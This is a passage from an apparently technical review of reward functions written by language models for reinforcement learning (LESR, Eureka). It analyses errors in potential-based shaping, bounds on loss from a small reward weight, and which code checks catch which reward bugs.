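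In the published check, the extra 0.81 favours finishing, so the best policy doesn't change. If the end state had a potential of −2 and the others 0, finishing would be worth $0.9 - 1.62 = -0.72$, while going back and forth between the first two states forever would be worth −0.47. The best policy would then never finish, even though the potential is bounded, as the proposition requires. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode really ends solves the problem.

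A change of subgoal causes a similar error. The published formula uses the old subgoal in both of its terms:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

Suppose the agent completes a subgoal and receives credit for a potential of 1. One step later, the program rates the same state by the new subgoal. That rating is 0, so the program subtracts nothing. The agent keeps the difference as a bonus for completing the subgoal, which violates Devlin and Kudenko's condition. Using the new subgoal $g'$ in the first term, as $\gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$, would restore the cancellation.

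The error matters because plans often contain unnecessary steps. On 20 gridworld tasks, the language model Qwen-2.5 wrote plans with eight subgoals on average, and about five of those matched nothing in the correct plan. With the published formula, an agent could earn a bonus for each of the five.

No training run has tested this shaping yet. Hounwanou and colleagues trained agents on a small DoorKey task with the shaping turned off, because calling the language model twice at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

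### Using LESR's reward as a potential

Generated code avoids that cost, since it runs without the language model. LESR's intrinsic reward $G$ depends on a single state and the features computed from it, which is all a potential needs. Instead of adding $w \cdot G$ at every step, the training program could remember the last value and add

$$w\,\big(\gamma\,G(s_{t+1}, F(s_{t+1})) - G(s_t, F(s_t))\big)$$

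*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two options for robot locomotion, rewarding the value of $\Phi$ itself and rewarding improvement in $\Phi$. Eureka's rewards don't fit the potential-based formula as they stand, because they can also depend on the action, but later work has extended the theory to potentials over states and actions.

The change would prevent the problem in the Swimmer example with two misaligned terms, where the reward, $s_3 - \ln(1+s_3)$, gives 0.19 at every step for swimming backwards at half a metre per second. Added directly, this reward is worth about 19 over a long episode before weighting. Used as a potential, it gives 0.19 once, when the swimmer gets up to speed, and then gradually offsets that gain by subtracting 0.0019 at each step.

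Turning LESR's reward into a potential might also remove much of what made it useful on Swimmer. With the usual discount, the best behaviour there is a quick lunge, and adding a potential-based reward would not change that. If LESR's reward helped partly by making continued swimming more attractive, it did so by changing the best policy. Speed is also a poor potential, because it rewards the swimmer for accelerating and penalises it for slowing down, but gives no further reward for maintaining a good speed. Distance covered would be better, but Swimmer's state doesn't include position. Potentials suit tasks where the state shows progress towards a goal, such as mazes.

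### How much protection a small weight gives

LESR relies on a different safeguard, the small weight $w$. Suppose the generated reward always stays between $-B$ and $B$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $I(\pi)$ its discounted total of generated reward, which must lie within $\pm B/(1-\gamma)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task and $\pi_w$ the best for the weighted sum, then

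$$J(\pi_w) + w\,I(\pi_w) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) + w\,I(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging this gives a limit on the loss:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_w) \;\le\; w\,\big(I(\pi_w) - I(\pi^*)\big) \;\le\; \frac{2wB}{1-\gamma}$$

With $w = 0.02$, $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 4. Whether that is small depends on the task. A HalfCheetah agent that receives about 10 per step has a discounted return of about 1,000, so it can lose at most 0.4%. A Swimmer agent that receives 0.1 per step has a return of about 10, so it could lose up to 40%. If a task gives a reward of 1 on success and nothing otherwise, a limit of 4 guarantees nothing. A generated reward of 1 with a weight of 0.02 adds the same amount per step as the bonus that made the DoorKey agent go round in circles.

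Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.2 on the Gym-Robotics tasks, which raises the limit to 40. The generated reward would have to stay within ±0.025 to keep this limit below a success reward of 1.

LESR's prompt sets no range for the reward, so $B$ can also be much larger than 1. With all three angular velocities at 2 radians per second, the angular part of the kinetic energy that the Swimmer programs compute is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4+4+4) = 6$. A reward equal to this energy would add 0.12 per step after weighting, more than the 0.1 that the swimmer gets from the task. At twice the speed, it would add 0.48. The swimmer could then get more reward by wriggling fast on the spot than by swimming.

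A designer who wants a firm limit has to clip the generated reward to a known range and choose $w$ to match the size of the environment reward. Reducing $w$ to zero during training would also reduce the limit to zero, though the agent might still need time to unlearn what it learned from the generated reward.

### Why a wrong feature does less harm

Appending a wrong feature to the state causes no loss at the optimum, even without a weight or potential, because the feature doesn't appear in $J(\pi)$ and the agent can ignore it.

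An agent may still take longer to find the best policy. Hounwanou and colleagues' DoorKey runs included an extreme case of a useless input, 384 extra numbers that encoded the current subgoal. The program that checked for completed subgoals never recognised the wording of the plans, so the agents stayed on the first subgoal for whole episodes. They succeeded 9.3% of the time, against 28.1% for agents without the extra input. The difference could easily be chance, because there were only three runs of each kind and far less training than the task usually needs, but slower learning is the kind of harm to expect.

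A feature can also mislead a network temporarily if it happens to correlate with reward early in training. More data corrects this mistake, because behaviour that works still earns more reward. If the reward itself is wrong, however, more data reinforces the wrong behaviour.

The LESR ablations after 300,000 steps fit this difference only loosely. On the five MuJoCo tasks, agents with only the new features scored 52% above TD3 on average, and their worst result was 4% below it. Agents with only the added reward averaged 19% above TD3 but scored 29% below it on Walker2d, a gap about the size that chance alone would produce.

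Features lose this safety when they replace the original state, feed into the reward, or return a value that isn't finite. In the last case, a single bad input can make every output of the network undefined and ruin the training run.

### What checks on the code can find

A designer can test a generated program before any agent trains with it. The usual checks find different kinds of error:

| Check | Finds or prevents | Misses |
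|---|---|---|
| running the code on made-up inputs | crashes, output in the wrong format | any wrong formula that runs |
| comparing it with the interface | undocumented variables, action numbers that don't exist | a real action number with the wrong meaning |
| unit tests with known answers | reversed signs, wrong indices | cases that nobody thought of |
| clipping | very large rewards | wrong signs, small bonuses that add up |
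| a person reading it | formulas that contradict their names | a poor balance between terms |

Wang, Tang and colleagues run every generated function in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that allows only basic operations. When a function fails, the language model gets the error message and up to three more attempts. In their comparison of three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 programs rejected, mostly because the response contained no usable function or the code tried to import a library. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 had none rejected. All the accepted programs used only documented variables and valid actions, yet agents trained with Haiku's revised rewards solved KeyCorridor less than half the time. The 0.02 bonus for walking forward would also have passed these checks.

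Clipping provides the $B$ in the limit above, but it can hide errors. In Python's NumPy library, the backwards-swimming reward $s_3 - \ln(1+s_3)$ returns infinity at −1 metre per second. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 turns this into 1, the highest possible reward. Below −1 the result is undefined, even after clipping. A program should therefore reject values that aren't finite before clipping.

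Unit tests would have found several of the mistakes in the published code. Calling the Swimmer reward with a forward velocity of 0.5 and then −0.5 shows that it returns a higher value for the wrong direction. Calling Eureka's spin penalty just above the threshold and again at high speed shows that the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. Testing the robot hand's rotation term with an object half a turn from its target would reveal the mistake there. But tests can miss the important case. Hounwanou and colleagues' three-state check gives each state a single potential, so it could not reveal what happens when the subgoal changes.

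Testing for reward flooding requires whole episodes. The program can replay two recorded episodes, one in which the agent succeeds and one in which it walks in circles until the time limit, and add up the reward in each using the agent's own discount factor. If the circling episode scores higher, the reward is wrong for that task. CARD also compares recorded episodes, but it divides by episode length, which would hide this error.

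Reading the code is still worthwhile, especially for the one program that wins the search. It helps to work out what each formula computes before looking at its name or comment, since a line called `penalty_torque` can look correct even if it uses the wrong entry of the state. For each term that adds reward at every step, it takes less than a minute to divide the largest per-step value by $1-\gamma$ and compare the result with the reward for finishing.
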